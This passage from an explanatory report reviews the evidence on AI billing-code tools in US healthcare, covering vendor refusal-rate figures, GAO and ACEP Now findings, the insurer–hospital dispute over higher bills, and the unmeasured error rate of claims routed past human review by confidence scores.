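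Vendors also cite drops in refused claims. Nym says that at one large health system using its software for radiology, the share of claims that insurers refused because of their coding fell from 0.0998% to 0.0030%. Nym acknowledges that fewer refusals don't prove every code is correct. An insurer also has little reason to refuse a claim that asks for too little.

GAO found few independent studies of accuracy, and the figure it cites for one system, more than 95% at five hospitals, comes from the developer. ACEP Now describes a study of 321,893 emergency visits in which researchers trained a model to predict billing codes, but they tested it on past records, not live billing. Insurers say that AI coding tools are raising bills. The American Hospital Association disputes this in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), pointing to sicker patients, and says that human validation remains essential. Both sides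 have money at stake, and GAO considers the overall effect on spending uncertain.

American healthcare providers already use confidence routing on a large scale, but their published results don't show whether it controls errors better than per-item approval or sampling. None of these accounts reports how many of the claims that no person checked later proved wrong, or compares those claims with ones that people approved individually.
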